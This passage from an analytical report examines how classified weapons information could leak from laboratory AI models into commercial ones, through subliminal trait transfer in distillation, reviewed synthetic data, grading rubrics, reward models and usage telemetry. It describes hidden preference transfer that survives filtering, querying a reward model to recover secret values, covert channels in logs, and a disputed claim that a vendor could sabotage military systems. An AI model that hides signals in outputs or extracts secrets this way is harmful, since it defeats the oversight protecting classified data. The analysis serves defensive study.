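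The effect may still matter to a vendor that distils its commercial models by training all their weights, because full training does not always remove it. The digit network's student still learns to recognise digits when all its weights are trained. Nief and colleagues also note that Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, using an OpenAI fine-tuning service whose method is not public. That service is no longer available for those models, so outsiders cannot repeat the result most relevant to a commercial vendor.

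### Filters, rewriting and *Phantom Transfer*

Draganov and colleagues looked for a version of the effect that worked with ordinary training data and across model families. They instructed a teacher model to favour a person, country or religion while giving short answers to everyday requests. They then removed every answer that referred to the favoured subject or that another model judged favourable to it. Students from other families still acquired the preference. After training on data from a Gemma teacher, GPT-4.1 named Catholicism as its favourite in response to roughly two-thirds of the relevant questions, while students trained on clean data almost never named the favoured subject.

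They then tried eleven defences that work on the data alone. Their main filters removed at most 6 per cent of the affected examples, even when the filtering model had a full description of the method and the target. Rewriting every answer with a different model helped more, but GPT-4.1 still named Catholicism in 44 per cent of answers and Ronald Reagan in 60 per cent, down from 80 per cent. With a smaller version of GPT-4.1, rewriting raised the preference for the United Kingdom.

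The work makes a strong case against relying on filters, but its relevance to secrets is limited. Unlike a list of numbers, a short answer to an everyday request leaves the teacher model some room to choose its tone and details, and transfer was much stronger with open-ended requests than with narrower ones. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites this work as evidence that broad prompts allow transfer between different models, but adds that the effect is most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model. Draganov and colleagues suggest that models from different companies learn similar associations between ways of writing and well-known subjects. GPT-4.1 already knew a lot about Catholicism, and the training only had to change its attitude. A public model that has never seen a classified measurement has no such association for training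 to strengthen.

### From preferences to facts

To pick up a preference for owls, the student has to favor one of many animals it can already name. A secret is harder to transfer because the student has to learn something it did not know. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested several intermediate cases.

They began with an ability the student already had in a weak form, counting how often a letter occurs in a string of words. The teacher was a copy of a Qwen model that they had trained to do this with 95 per cent accuracy. A student trained only on the sampled text of 11,000 of the teacher's ordinary answers, none of them about letters or spelling, improved from 27 to 60 per cent. A Nemotron model from Nvidia trained the same way on a teacher's answers scored 9.5 per cent, against 9.3 per cent for its control, although it reached 81 per cent when they taught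 it the task directly.

To create content that no public model could have, the researchers built a small random neural network with 420 parameters and trained the teacher to predict its results. The teacher needed 50,000 examples to learn to take four whole numbers and return the four numbers the network would produce. The student then trained on the teacher's soft labels for 250,000 lists of words and 10,000 everyday answers, from which the researchers had removed all digits and anything related to the task. The soft labels covered only the 32 most probable tokens at each position.

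The usual score for such predictions, *R*², is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for always guessing the average. The teacher scored 0.92 and the student 0.38, while a straight-line formula for each of the four results, with about 20 coefficients in all, scores 0.27. The student had therefore learned a rough version of an arbitrary function from text about other things. When trained on sampled text instead of soft labels, the student scored 0.00, although it learned to answer with four numbers. Two other random networks gave weaker results.

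This is the best evidence that a model can pass on new content without mentioning it, but it is far from showing that a model could pass on a document this way. An arbitrary function that governs 50,000 examples probably affects more of a teacher's behaviour than one number in a report does. The student's knowledge was also approximate, as if it had learned that the ginger biscuits need about ten minutes but not that they need eleven. Approximate values can still matter, since a rough figure for a classified quantity may itself be classified.

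None of these experiments planted a specific fact in a teacher, such as an invented melting point, and looked for it in a student trained on unrelated text. *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data* (Behrens and Zdeborová, 2025) comes closer in one respect, because it studies what a teacher has memorised. Behrens and Zdeborová trained teachers on inputs paired with random labels, which a teacher can get right only by memorising them. They then trained a student on some of the inputs with the teacher's soft labels and tested it on the rest.

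One teacher was GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. It memorised 6,000 sequences of three random numbers, each with a random label from 1,000 possibilities. Students trained on the teacher's soft labels for 20, 50 and 80 per cent of the sequences gave the right label for 21, 52 and 65 per cent, respectively, of the sequences they had never seen. Guessing would succeed 0.1 per cent of the time, so the soft labels for some sequences must have contained information about the labels of others.

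A simpler classifier shows why this can happen. Suppose a teacher has 1,600 weights and has memorised random yes-or-no labels for about 2,000 inputs. Its raw score for an input is a weighted sum, so each score the student sees gives it one equation in the teacher's weights. With 1,600 independent equations, the student can solve for all the weights and then give the teacher's answer for any input. Behrens and Zdeborová found that a student shown 80 per cent of such a data set gave the teacher's answer for at least 99 per cent of the rest. The student doesn't need to start from the same weights as the teacher, because the equations determine the weights wherever it starts.

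For a weapons laboratory, the risk lies in archives that mix classified and unclassified records. If the result carries over to large models, a derivative's soft labels for the unclassified records could reveal something about the classified ones, and staff might release those labels thinking them safe. However, the GPT-2 students trained on soft labels that covered all 1,000 possible answers, and their test questions had exactly the same format as their training questions. In a related test on simpler networks, deleting an answer's entry from the soft labels made students much worse at giving that answer, and dropping the smallest probabilities also worsened their performance. Behrens and Zdeborová used small models and synthetic data, and they say it remains unclear how far their results extend to deeper networks.

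Borkar and colleagues found evidence to the contrary. They trained a 12-billion-parameter teacher on a million web passages, then distilled it into a 1.4-billion-parameter student using soft labels on the same passages. They counted a passage as memorised if a model, given its first 50 tokens, produced exactly the next 50. The teacher had memorised 1,955 passages that an ordinarily trained model of the student's size had not. The student had memorised 18 of these, or 0.9 per cent, even though all 1,955 were in its training data.

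Distillation on teacher-written text passed on 2.7 times as many of these passages as distillation on soft labels, probably because such text can repeat a memorised passage word for word. Borkar and colleagues also cite earlier work on machine translation in which students typically inherited what their teachers had memorised. Their test would not detect a fact that the student had learned in different words. Their student was also about a ninth of the teacher's size, but a commercial sibling of a classified derivative could be as large as the derivative.

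### Which public models share a base with a classified derivative?

A vendor could meet the shared-base condition unintentionally by building a public model from the same base as a classified derivative. If the laboratories fine-tuned one of the OpenAI models on Venado, any other product OpenAI had made from the same base would meet the condition. Vendors seldom publish which products share a base, so the laboratories would have to ask.

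The condition is easier to meet with downloadable models. Anyone can download the models behind the laboratories' Chandler prototype and train them further, so a company with no connection to the laboratories could build a student that shares a base with the derivative.

Two models built from the same base may still become too different for the transfer to work. Kitkana and Arora describe the theorem as applying when the student starts sufficiently close to the teacher, and a commercial model may be trained extensively after it splits from the common base. Nobody has measured how much of that training would end the transfer between large commercial models.

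A newly pretrained successor usually starts from fresh random weights and often has a different design. Its outputs then depend on its weights differently than the old model's do, as with the second student in the two-weight example, so the theorem gives no reason to expect hidden transfer. A product's name does not show whether its weights started fresh, because a vendor can sell a retrained old base under a new version number or start a new model from an old checkpoint to save computing time. A security officer should ask for the lineage of the weights.

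### What would stop hidden transfer

Using a different base model is the best technical barrier when the data have nothing to do with the secret. The number-list experiments, the letter-counting experiments and the theorem all support this. The barrier is less certain for broad everyday text, given the results of *Phantom Transfer*, and for soft labels on questions close to the secret.

Withholding soft labels is easy and probably very effective against the transfer of detailed content, since the random function did not transfer at all through sampled text. Dubiński and colleagues also taught a teacher to reply in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Students trained with soft labels on 90,000 number lists did so in 24 per cent of cases, while those trained on sampled text needed 4.5 million lists to reach a peak of 17 per cent. But letter counting improved through a modest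 amount of plain text, so withholding soft labels can fail to stop the transfer of abilities that the student already has in part.

Paraphrasing outputs with an unrelated model weakened most of the preferences that Draganov and colleagues tested. But Liu and colleagues cite another study in which transfer between copies of the same model survived faithful paraphrasing. A laboratory could paraphrase outputs as an extra precaution, but the evidence does not justify assuming that this prevents transfer.

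Developers can also try to block the transfer while they train the student. Liu and colleagues measured how far a student moved towards a known trait and penalised movement beyond a narrow band. This cut the misaligned answers of their Qwen student from 29.5 to 6.4 per cent with no loss of accuracy on the main task. On Llama it reduced the preference for owls to below 1 per cent but lowered accuracy by about four points. A less specific method, which holds the student close to its original behaviour early in training, had worked in small language models, but in Kitkana and Arora's digit network it lowered the student's accuracy only from 55 to 49 per cent.

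The targeted method requires its user to specify the trait in advance, so a vendor that wanted to block a classified fact would have to include that fact in its own training software. A laboratory could do more because it holds both the derivative and the base model. It could compare their predictions and remove the text where they diverge, much as Schrodi and colleagues did with divergence tokens. Nobody has tested whether this would protect facts as well as preferences. A watermark in the derivative's text might later help show that someone had trained on it, but it would not prevent the transfer.

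Never training another model on a derivative's outputs removes the channel completely. Ordinary classification review would not prevent such training, because reviewers judge what a document reveals to its readers. A list of random numbers reveals nothing to them, so a reviewer would have no grounds for withholding it. A separate rule would have to forbid releasing a derivative's outputs as training data, even when every item is unclassified. The rule could leave single documents to ordinary review, since the student models in these experiments trained on thousands of outputs, usually 10,000 or more.

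## Can classified content pass human review inside synthetic data and test sets?

A classified fact can also leave a laboratory in text that a reviewer has read and approved. Synthetic data raise this risk because a model can write far more than people have time to read closely. A laboratory might still want to release some to help a vendor improve its public model. If that model is poor at materials science, the vendor could train it on worked problems from a better-informed model, or measure its progress with that model's exam questions. Nobody has publicly reported such a release from a classified derivative, so the best evidence comes from the review rules and documented past mistakes.

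### From the derivative to a public model

Suppose laboratory staff ask a classified derivative for a million unclassified one-page problems with solutions. The derivative draws on whatever its weights contain, and nothing in the weights marks which facts are classified. Staff can tell it to avoid classified subjects, but it would then have to apply a very large body of guidance. A Department of Energy review (2022) counted 128 classification guides and found 3,374 topics on national security information in 88 of them, excluding Restricted Data.

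Software then filters the batch. The simplest filter looks for particular words. The department publishes a key word list for Restricted Data, which its scientific information office, OSTI, includes among its openness documents. In a batch about weapons-related science, a word filter would flag thousands of harmless pages and miss a page that gives a secret number without using any of the listed words. A language model might filter better, but it would probably have to learn classified facts to recognise them, which would make it another classified derivative.

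Whatever passes the filter goes to classification reviewers. The Department of Energy sets out its review requirements in *Identifying Classified Information* (2014). According to *All materials within a classified subject area must be reviewed*, a summary by UCOR, one of the department's contractors, the requirements cover every document in a subject area that has classification guidance, even if the document turns out to be unclassified. If that summary is right, a laboratory could not check a sample of the million pages and release the rest.

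Who reviews a document depends on where it is going. Under the department's rule in the Federal Register, the Office of Classification, or an official the department has authorized, must review anything intended for public release that might contain Restricted Data. For other documents, the rule requires only a derivative classifier, someone trained to apply existing guidance in their own field. A data set that a laboratory sends to a vendor under contract does not fit neatly into either category. The vendor is not the public, but it may train a public model on the data, so a cautious laboratory would treat the transfer as a public release.

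Staff then copy the approved files to an unclassified system. A synthetic data file often holds more than a problem and its solution, and may include the prompt, the archive passage that the derivative worked from, and token probabilities, which can carry hidden signals. If reviewers saw only the problem and solution, the laboratory could release a classified source passage with them. To prevent this, staff can delete every field that nobody reviewed and check that the file they move is identical to the one that reviewers approved.

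The laboratory can ask for the files back until the vendor starts training. After that, engineers may have rewritten the problems, mixed them with other data and trained the model on them several times. Recalling the files at that point would not change the model's weights.

### What makes the review hard

If a reviewer spends five minutes on each page, a million pages take about 83,000 hours, or 46 years of one person's work. The reviewers must also be specialists, and the laboratories have been short of them. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Allegation of Unauthorized Derivative Classifier Reviewing Documents* (2022) describes an employee at Los Alamos who reviewed and marked five documents without the required training or authority. An authorised reviewer later found all five markings correct. The inspectors concluded that the laboratory's classification office had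 historically had too few staff. The department had identified this deficiency in 2017, and it remained open in 2019. Two online systems listed authorised reviewers, but internal documents did not have to go through them. Los Alamos told the inspectors that a 2021 change to its hiring had attracted more scientists and engineers.

Paraphrasing removes the clues that reviewers normally rely on. An archived page has a date, an author, a subject and often a classification marking, and a reviewer can look up related documents. A paraphrased version has none of these. Rewording a classified fact does not declassify it, but the reviewer has to recognise it without knowing which document it came from, if any.

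A worked solution can imply a secret number without containing it. Suppose the biscuit company's model writes this problem: "An oven belt is 22 metres long and moves at 2 metres a minute. If a tray of ginger biscuits enters every 30 seconds, how many trays are in the oven at once?" The solution is 22. Neither the problem nor the solution mentions the secret baking time, but dividing 22 metres by 2 metres a minute gives eleven minutes. A filter that searches for "eleven minutes" will pass the page, and so will a reviewer who checks only the arithmetic.

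Combinations of facts are even harder to review. The rule describes classification by association, in which two or more unclassified facts combine to form a classified statement. The biscuit company might let staff mention that ginger biscuits go through oven 3 and, elsewhere, that oven 3 runs on an eleven-minute cycle. Either statement is harmless alone, but together they reveal the baking time. The rule also provides for classification by compilation, in which many unclassified items, often similar ones, become classified because of how someone has selected or arranged them, or because the set is complete. One delivery of ground ginger reveals little about a recipe, but five years of deliveries of every ingredient would reveal the proportions.

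The Department of Energy's *Report on Inadvertent Releases of Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data* (1999) warned that isolated pieces of information help intelligence services that assemble a larger picture from fragments. A million documents contain about 500 billion pairs, and reviewers who divide the work may never see both documents in a revealing pair. If no classification guide covers a compilation of nuclear weapons data, only the director of the Office of Classification can decide whether it is classified.

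Training puts all the documents into one set of weights. The results of O'Neill and colleagues suggest that the public model might not connect two facts by itself, but a user could ask for each one separately and connect them.

### Test questions, grading rubrics and reward models

A laboratory might release a test instead of training data, so that a vendor can measure how well its public model handles a subject. The answer key states facts outright. Even without the key, the options in a multiple-choice question can narrow the possibilities. If a question offers 10, 11, 12 and 13 minutes for the ginger biscuits, and one of the options is right, the reader can infer that the true time is in that range.

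Grading rubrics, the instructions for marking longer answers, can reveal more than the questions do. "Accept 10.5 to 11.5 minutes" gives both the value and the tolerance. A competitor who reads "Deduct a mark for 14 minutes, the time in most cookbooks" learns that the published figure is wrong. People with access to Restricted Data are not allowed to confirm or expand on suspected secrets in the open literature, because the department considers that commenting can do greater damage by confirming the information. A rubric that marks answers compiled from open sources would also confirm which information is accurate.

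A reward model marks answers automatically by giving each one a score, which developers use in reinforcement learning to make good answers more likely. If a laboratory trained a reward model on classified documents, the model's weights would contain no text for a reviewer to read, but anyone who could run the model could search for the secrets. In the ginger biscuit example, a competitor could submit the same recipe with every baking time from 1 to 60 minutes and keep the one with the highest score.

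A recipe with several secret values is still easy to search for if the reward model scores each value separately. With *k* values and *n* candidates for each, there are *n*^*k* possible recipes, but varying one value at a time takes at most *kn* attempts. For five values with 60 candidates each, that is 300 attempts instead of about 778 million. Real scores would be noisier, and a reward model that learned only general quality would not reveal exact values.

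A vendor could also pass on the secret unintentionally by training its public model with such a reward model. The results of Tan and colleagues suggest that this would not teach the public model a random code, but the model may easily guess an ordinary quantity. If the secret figure is "eleven", a model that usually answers "ten" or "twelve" will sometimes answer "eleven", and the reward model would then reinforce that answer.

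The classification rule defines classified matter as anything in physical or electronic form that "contains or reveals classified information", which is broad enough to include a rubric or a set of weights. A derivative classifier who can't find guidance that applies to a reward model isn't allowed to decide alone whether the model is classified. If nobody else finds any guidance, the question goes to the Office of Classification, and the laboratory must meanwhile protect the model at least as Secret Restricted Data. But engineers may never submit the model for review because they regard it as software.

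### How often reviewers have missed Restricted Data

Nobody has published an error rate for reviewers of synthetic data, but there is an unusually large record of reviewers' errors on paper files. In the 1990s, US agencies declassified old files in bulk under an executive order and opened them at the National Archives. Congress then required the Department of Energy to report any nuclear weapons information the agencies had released by mistake, and its reviewers began re-examining files already open to the public.

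The 1999 report covers some of the worst cases, including several files containing Restricted Data that earlier officials had marked correctly but the agencies had released anyway. The Department of Energy found compelling evidence in only one case that a researcher had obtained and used the information, which concerned the deployment of weapons abroad in the early 1950s. A follow-up that December by the Department of Energy (1999) found only 25 problem documents in a much larger set of records.

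Aftergood (2006), in *DOE Reports on Inadvertent Disclosures of Classified Info*, gives running totals obtained by William Burr of the National Security Archive, a research group. Since 1999, the Department of Energy had examined 204 million pages for nearly $22 million and found 2,766 documents containing classified information. Each classified page had cost about $3,300 to find, which implies some 6,600 classified pages, or about 33 per million examined. The page total evidently excludes the roughly 14,890 pages in the August 1999 report.

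An average hides enormous variation between sets of records. The table compares seven reports to Congress, including the Department of Energy's *Third Report on Inadvertent Releases of Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data* (2001), its next report, from August 2001, and its *Twenty-Fifth Report on Inadvertent Releases of Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data* (2007). The figures for May 2006 come from *Inadvertent Disclosures of DOE Classified Info Drop Sharply* (2006), a note by the Federation of American Scientists. All counts combine Restricted Data with Formerly Restricted Data.

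| Report | Pages examined | Classified pages found | Rate per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Energy, August 1999 | 948,000 | about 14,890 | 15,700 |
| Department of Energy, December 1999 | 52 million | about 40 | 0.8 |
| Department of Energy, May 2001 | 100 million | 840 | 8.4 |
| Department of Energy, August 2001 | 28 million | 60 | 2.1 |
| FAS, May 2006 | 2.5 million | 9 | 3.6 |
| Aftergood, August 2006 | 465,000 | 736 | 1,580 |
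| Department of Energy, May 2007 | 4.03 million | 1,193 | 296 |

The highest rate is about 20,000 times the lowest. Much of the difference probably reflects the files' subjects, since a reviewer has more chances to make a mistake in a collection on nuclear tests than in one on embassy budgets. In the reports that most clearly distinguished Restricted Data proper, it appeared on only 80 of the 840 pages in May 2001 and 339 of the 1,193 in May 2007. The rest concerned the military use of weapons, such as storage locations and stockpile numbers.

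Wrong markings contributed to many of the errors. Officials had improperly marked 225 of the 288 documents in the May 2001 report, and the Department of Energy found the same fault in 470 of 489 documents in another report. The mistakes also came from other agencies, chiefly the State Department, the armed services and the National Archives. Neither the 2001 nor the 2007 report identified any classified documents that originated with the Department of Energy.

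Training reviewers seems to have helped. The Department of Energy (2004) found 315 problem documents in 1.36 million older pages, but only three in 1.66 million pages that agencies had declassified more recently. The two groups contained different records, so training may not explain the whole difference. *Withdrawal of previously declassified U.S. federal records*, a Wikipedia list, shows no withdrawals from 2017 to 2025, but calculating an error rate would require the number of pages examined.

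### The rate applied to a million documents

If each of the million synthetic documents is one page long, about 33 pages would contain classified content after review at the average rate. At the lowest rate in the table, it would be about one page, and at the highest, 15,700.

These figures are a loose guide because the archive rate combines two quantities. Let *c* be the share of documents that contain classified information before review and *m* the share of those that reviewers miss. Among *N* documents, the expected number that get through is

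*E* = *N* × *c* × *m*.

The archive reports do not give the number of classified pages that reviewers caught the first time, so they provide only the product *c* × *m*. An average of 33 per million could mean that one page in a thousand was classified and reviewers missed 3.3 per cent of those pages. But a derivative trained on weapons documents might put classified information on a much larger share of its pages. If *c* were 5 per cent and reviewers still missed 3.3 per cent, about 1,650 documents in every million would get through.

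Other differences would make reviewing the synthetic data easier in some ways and harder in others. Department of Energy specialists would do the review, and they know Restricted Data better than the State Department's reviewers did in the 1990s. They would also be suspicious of the batch from the start, but they would have no old markings to alert them. The archive figures are probably too low as well, because the re-examination was quick. Burr put its average cost at 9 cents a page, which would pay for six or seven seconds of a reviewer's time at $50 an hour. The U.S. Code still lets agencies skip page-by-page review for records "highly unlikely" to contain nuclear weapons information, but a weapons model's output could hardly qualify.

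Whether the missed pages repeat the same secret matters as much as how many there are. If 33 pages contain 33 different secrets, a public model sees each one once per pass and may retain only a trace of it. But the same secret may appear on many pages, because a derivative tends to repeat facts that were common in its training data, and reviewers who miss an unfamiliar paraphrase once may well miss it again. If all 33 pages contain the same secret, the experiment by Noor and colleagues suggests that the model could learn to reproduce it. However, they planted fixed strings in a small data set, and 33 paraphrases in a vendor's much larger training run could leave a weaker trace.

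The archives could also withdraw documents from public access, a remedy that would not work for a trained model. Officials withdrew the 288 documents in the May 2001 report, although three had already appeared on the internet.

### The classifier that Anthropic and NNSA built

A small, deliberate transfer of classified expertise has already improved a commercial AI system. In April 2024, NNSA began testing whether Anthropic's Claude models would give out dangerous nuclear information. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), Anthropic believed this was the first use of a leading AI model in a top secret environment.

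After a year of tests, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of indicators that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. According to Anthropic's August 2025 announcement of the project, NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that allowed the company's staff to use it. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, a model that labels conversations much as a spam filter labels email.

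The partners then had to test the classifier without NNSA revealing secrets or Anthropic revealing its users' conversations. NNSA supplied example prompts, and Anthropic used them to generate synthetic ones, some harmful and some benign. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300. Anthropic ran them through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked the labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

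In preliminary tests the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms. It labelled the other 5.2 per cent benign, as Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) points out. Anthropic also reported that 96.2 per cent of all labels were correct. Since there were no false alarms, the remaining 3.8 per cent must all have been missed harmful prompts, so about 73 per cent of the test set was harmful. If the set had 300 prompts, only about 80 were benign. A classifier that wrongly flagged nearly 4 per cent of benign prompts on average would still have a one-in-twenty chance of labelling all 80 correctly.

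By the time of the announcement, Anthropic was running the classifier experimentally on a percentage of Claude's traffic. It caught harmful test prompts from company staff who did not know it was running. It also flagged harmless conversations about nuclear weapons when events in the Middle East put the subject in the news. Anthropic cleared these with a second tool that summarises several flagged conversations together. The company planned to share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

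A classifier of this kind could help screen synthetic data, but Anthropic built it to detect dangerous conversations, not classified facts. It might not flag a page that gives a secret property of an ordinary material.

The project's better lesson for a laboratory is how little information crossed the boundary. NNSA officials wrote a list for release and could read every line of it, along with the example prompts. Each time they confirmed or corrected a label, they gave Anthropic at most one bit of information, so a round of 300 labels passed on at most 300 bits. That is enough to encode eleven random eight-digit numbers, but the labels probably conveyed far less, because Anthropic already knew what labels to expect. By comparison, a million synthetic pages would hold 1.5 billion bits, at 500 tokens a page and the 3 bits per token assumed earlier for a laboratory's archive.

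## How could prompts, ratings and telemetry from classified use reach the vendor?

A model in daily use produces far more text than NNSA's list of indicators contains, and unlike the list, none of it is written for release. Sandia's staff had put nearly 4 million questions to SandiaAI Chat, the laboratory's chatbot for unclassified work, by October 2025, according to Sandia Lab News' *SandiaAI Chat*. If each question and its answer came to 500 tokens, the records would total 2 billion tokens, about thirteen times the size of the laboratory archive assumed earlier. A classified chatbot with similar traffic could accumulate a second archive of weapons information in files that its administrators regard as logs.

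Vendors value records of classified use because they show what users ask and where a model fails. These records can reach a vendor if someone copies them, or as telemetry, the measurements and reports that software automatically sends to its maker.

### What a deployed model records

Which records exist depends on how engineers set up the service. The table lists the common kinds and what a vendor would normally do with them if no law or contract forbade it.

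| Record | Can it carry weapons information? | Normal use by a vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and uploaded files | Yes, up to whole documents | Realistic training questions and tests |
| Answers | Yes, including facts from retrieved passages | Examples for supervised fine-tuning, if users liked them |
| Ratings | Very little alone, but a rating attached to an exchange shows which answer is right | Training reward models |
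| Corrections | Yes, often the exact fact the model got wrong | Model answers for supervised fine-tuning |
| Safety-filter flags | Very little alone, but systems often store them with the text | Retraining filters and teaching models what to refuse |
| Crash dumps | Yes, whatever was in memory | Repairing software, rarely training |
| Caches | Yes, as text or as numbers computed from it | Faster answers, rarely training |
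| Usage counts | No text, but patterns can be revealing | Planning capacity and choosing what to improve |

Users' corrections are the most direct risk. An employee of the biscuit company who types "No, eleven minutes, not ten" has written a training example that contains the secret and identifies the model's mistake.

A safety filter that screens for conversations about nuclear weapons would flag much of a weapons laboratory's ordinary work, so its log would collect the most sensitive exchanges in one place. Vendors have good reason to study flagged conversations. Anthropic says its safeguards team, which handles misuse of Claude, also influences how the company trains its models.

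Engineers can easily overlook crash dumps and caches because they think of them as technical files. A crash dump is a copy of a program's memory at the moment it failed, and it can include the prompt, the answer and any passages retrieved from an archive. A cache may hold the intermediate numbers that the model computed for each token of a prompt. A reviewer would see only numbers, but someone with the same weights, such as the vendor, could often recover the text by running the model on each possible next token and comparing the results with the cached numbers.

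Usage counts contain no text, but an outsider could infer from a sudden rise in questions from the team responsible for one warhead that the team had found a problem.

Prompts can also be used to test models. Stefan Domino, a fluid dynamics expert at Sandia, told Sandia Lab News that he had written prompts that a model could not answer without certain documents. He compared SandiaAI Chat's answers before and after uploading the documents, to work out how to evaluate a separate model that the three laboratories are developing. This is sensible with unclassified material, but a similar set of prompts from a classified system would show a vendor which subjects its public model does not know, and the answer key would contain the missing information.

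### How a rating becomes a reward signal

Suppose the biscuit company's chatbot offers two answers to a question about ginger biscuits, "ten minutes" and "eleven minutes", and a baker clicks on the second. The click carries at most one bit of information, but to train on it, the vendor also needs the prompt *x*, the preferred answer *y*₁ and the rejected answer *y*₂.

A reward model gives each answer a score *r*. In the standard method, the difference between two scores determines the probability that a user prefers the first answer:

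*P* = 1 / (1 + exp[−(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂))]).

Training minimises −log *P*. If both answers start with the same score, *P* is 50 per cent. Training on the baker's choice then raises the score of "eleven" and lowers that of "ten". When ratings from many bakers have widened the gap between the scores to 2, *P* is about 88 per cent.

The vendor then uses the scores to train its public model, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the model's earlier behaviour. If π₀(*y*) is the earlier probability of an answer and β sets the strength of the penalty, the best the training can do is

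π(*y*) ∝ π₀(*y*) exp[*r*(*x*, *y*)/β].

Suppose the public model used to answer "ten" 60 per cent of the time, "twelve" 30 per cent and "eleven" 10 per cent. If "eleven" scores 2 points more than the others, its share rises to 45 per cent when β is 1 and to 86 per cent when β is 0.5. The public model has learned the secret baking time without training on the recipe. Some developers skip the reward model and adjust the public model directly on the pairs of answers, which exposes it to the text as well.

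As with a reward model trained on classified documents, the danger is greatest for quantities that an outsider could guess but not confirm. Weapons scientists, unlike members of the public, know which answer about such a quantity is right, so their ratings are unusually useful for training and unusually revealing.

Sending the vendor the ratings without the text removes most of the risk, but also most of the benefit. A vendor that learns only that users liked 61 per cent of answers can compare two versions of a model, but it cannot train a reward model on that figure.

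### Three ways to deploy a model

The OpenAI model at Los Alamos runs on Venado, a government machine with no outside connection. In May 2025 an OpenAI representative brought the weights of the o3 model to the laboratory under armed guard, in locked metal briefcases, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. Staff use the model from their desktop computers much as anyone uses ChatGPT, but the laboratory's computers form a closed system, so prompts and ratings cannot reach OpenAI over the internet. They could leave only if someone carried out a drive, a printed log or a file for a repair request, or sent them through an approved transfer point.

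The vendor has a much larger role in the classified cloud service that OpenAI agreed to provide to the Pentagon in February 2026. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a cloud-only deployment with a "safety stack" that the company runs itself. The company says this will let it verify independently that nobody crosses its limits on surveillance, autonomous weapons and automated high-stakes decisions, and that this verification includes "running and updating classifiers". Besides the embedded engineers, cleared safety researchers will "help improve systems over time".

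To check whether someone is using a model for mass surveillance, a classifier has to read that person's prompts. The agreement therefore puts the vendor's software, and some of its staff, next to the classified exchanges. OpenAI does not explain where the system keeps its logs, who can read them or what data the company uses to update the classifiers. No secrets leave if engineers train an update on public data and send it in, but if they train it on flagged exchanges inside the classified cloud, the updated classifier is itself a classified derivative and has to stay there. A company that prefers to maintain one classifier for all its customers would have a reason to take it out of the classified cloud.

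The contract may answer these questions, but the government redacted the entire "System Oversight" section in the February 27 version that Biddle describes. The agreement also covers the Pentagon, not the weapons laboratories, so little of the traffic would be Restricted Data.

Anthropic gave nearly the opposite account of its own Pentagon deployment. Thiyagu Ramasamy, who heads its public-sector business, told a court that Claude ran on an isolated system managed by a contractor. According to AIChief's summary of his declaration, Anthropic could not see what users typed, extract data or install changes without the Pentagon's approval and action. Updates also needed the cloud provider's consent, according to LLMBase's *Anthropic Claude Sabotage Claims Disputed in Court Filing* (2026). Both companies had reasons for their emphasis, since Anthropic was contesting a government claim that it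 could sabotage military systems and OpenAI was defending its agreement against critics who doubted that it could enforce its limits. Still, the two accounts show that "deployed in a classified cloud" can mean that the vendor sees nothing or that it monitors every request.

Other vendors may have chosen arrangements in between. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that by May 1, 2026, the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies on classified systems. None of the xAI or Google contract documents that Biddle obtained has an oversight section.

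SandiaAI Chat handles sensitive but unclassified information in a part of Microsoft's Azure cloud that Sandia controls. Project manager Mike Vigil says in Sandia National Laboratories' *SandiaAI chat* that only Sandia has access to the questions and answers, and that the model does not learn from earlier questions. Microsoft's *Sandia saves employees countless hours a month with a secure AI chat* (2025) reports that Sandia gets new versions as what its chief information officer calls a snapshot of each released model.

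Sandia also handles the monitoring itself. Azure supplies filters that act during a conversation and others that look for abuse afterwards, but Sandia's staff check the flagged requests. By February 2025 they had found only false alarms. Sandia's own data scientists were to study the usage records, and the project team read all of the roughly 1,500 comments users had sent by October.

Some information still reaches Microsoft. The company limits how many questions Sandia can ask at once and how long the answers can be, and it has to measure the traffic to enforce those limits. Sandia's cybersecurity team also found ways around the safety filters and reported them to Microsoft. Such reports let a vendor fix faults without receiving the logs.

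The main nuclear risk with SandiaAI Chat is that someone enters classified information by mistake. If that happened once in a million questions, 4 million questions would include about four spills. Users have been able to upload documents since August 2025, so one mistake could now involve a whole file. If Sandia's description is accurate, the spill would stay in Sandia's part of the cloud and out of any vendor's training data, but staff would still have to find every copy in logs, caches and backups.

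### Monitoring a model without exporting its records

Good monitoring requires keeping records for some time. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that sophisticated misuse can extend over many sessions and accounts, so software that checks each exchange and then discards it will miss the pattern. Anthropic therefore began keeping customers' data for 30 days when it released Claude Fable 5. Many customers in regulated industries found this hard to accept.

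Under the alternative that Anthropic announced in September 2026, customers can store the records in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's automated systems search a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse and send any flags to the customer's staff, so no Anthropic employee has to read them. OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier, according to The Stack.

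A classified network would need a stricter version, because Anthropic's software still has to process the text. The detector would have to run entirely inside the network, and its flags would have to stay there. Cleared vendor staff could also work inside the network to study failures and repair the classified copy. They would leave their notes there but would still remember what they had seen.

Updates can enter a classified network through a data diode, which lets data travel in only one direction. One common design has a light source on the outside and only a light detector on the inside, so no signal can return. The inner computer can't confirm that a file has arrived, so the sender has to repeat the transmission or add error-correcting data. The vendor also can't learn through the diode whether the update worked.

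Content-free logs can supply some of that information. The software chooses codes from a fixed list instead of copying error messages, which may quote a prompt. A daily report with 50 fields and 16 possible codes in each carries at most 200 bits, enough for seven random eight-digit numbers if someone deliberately hid secrets in it. A report with nothing hidden in it would reveal far less. This limit would no longer hold if even one field allowed free text, and reviewers would still have to consider whether usage patterns were classified.

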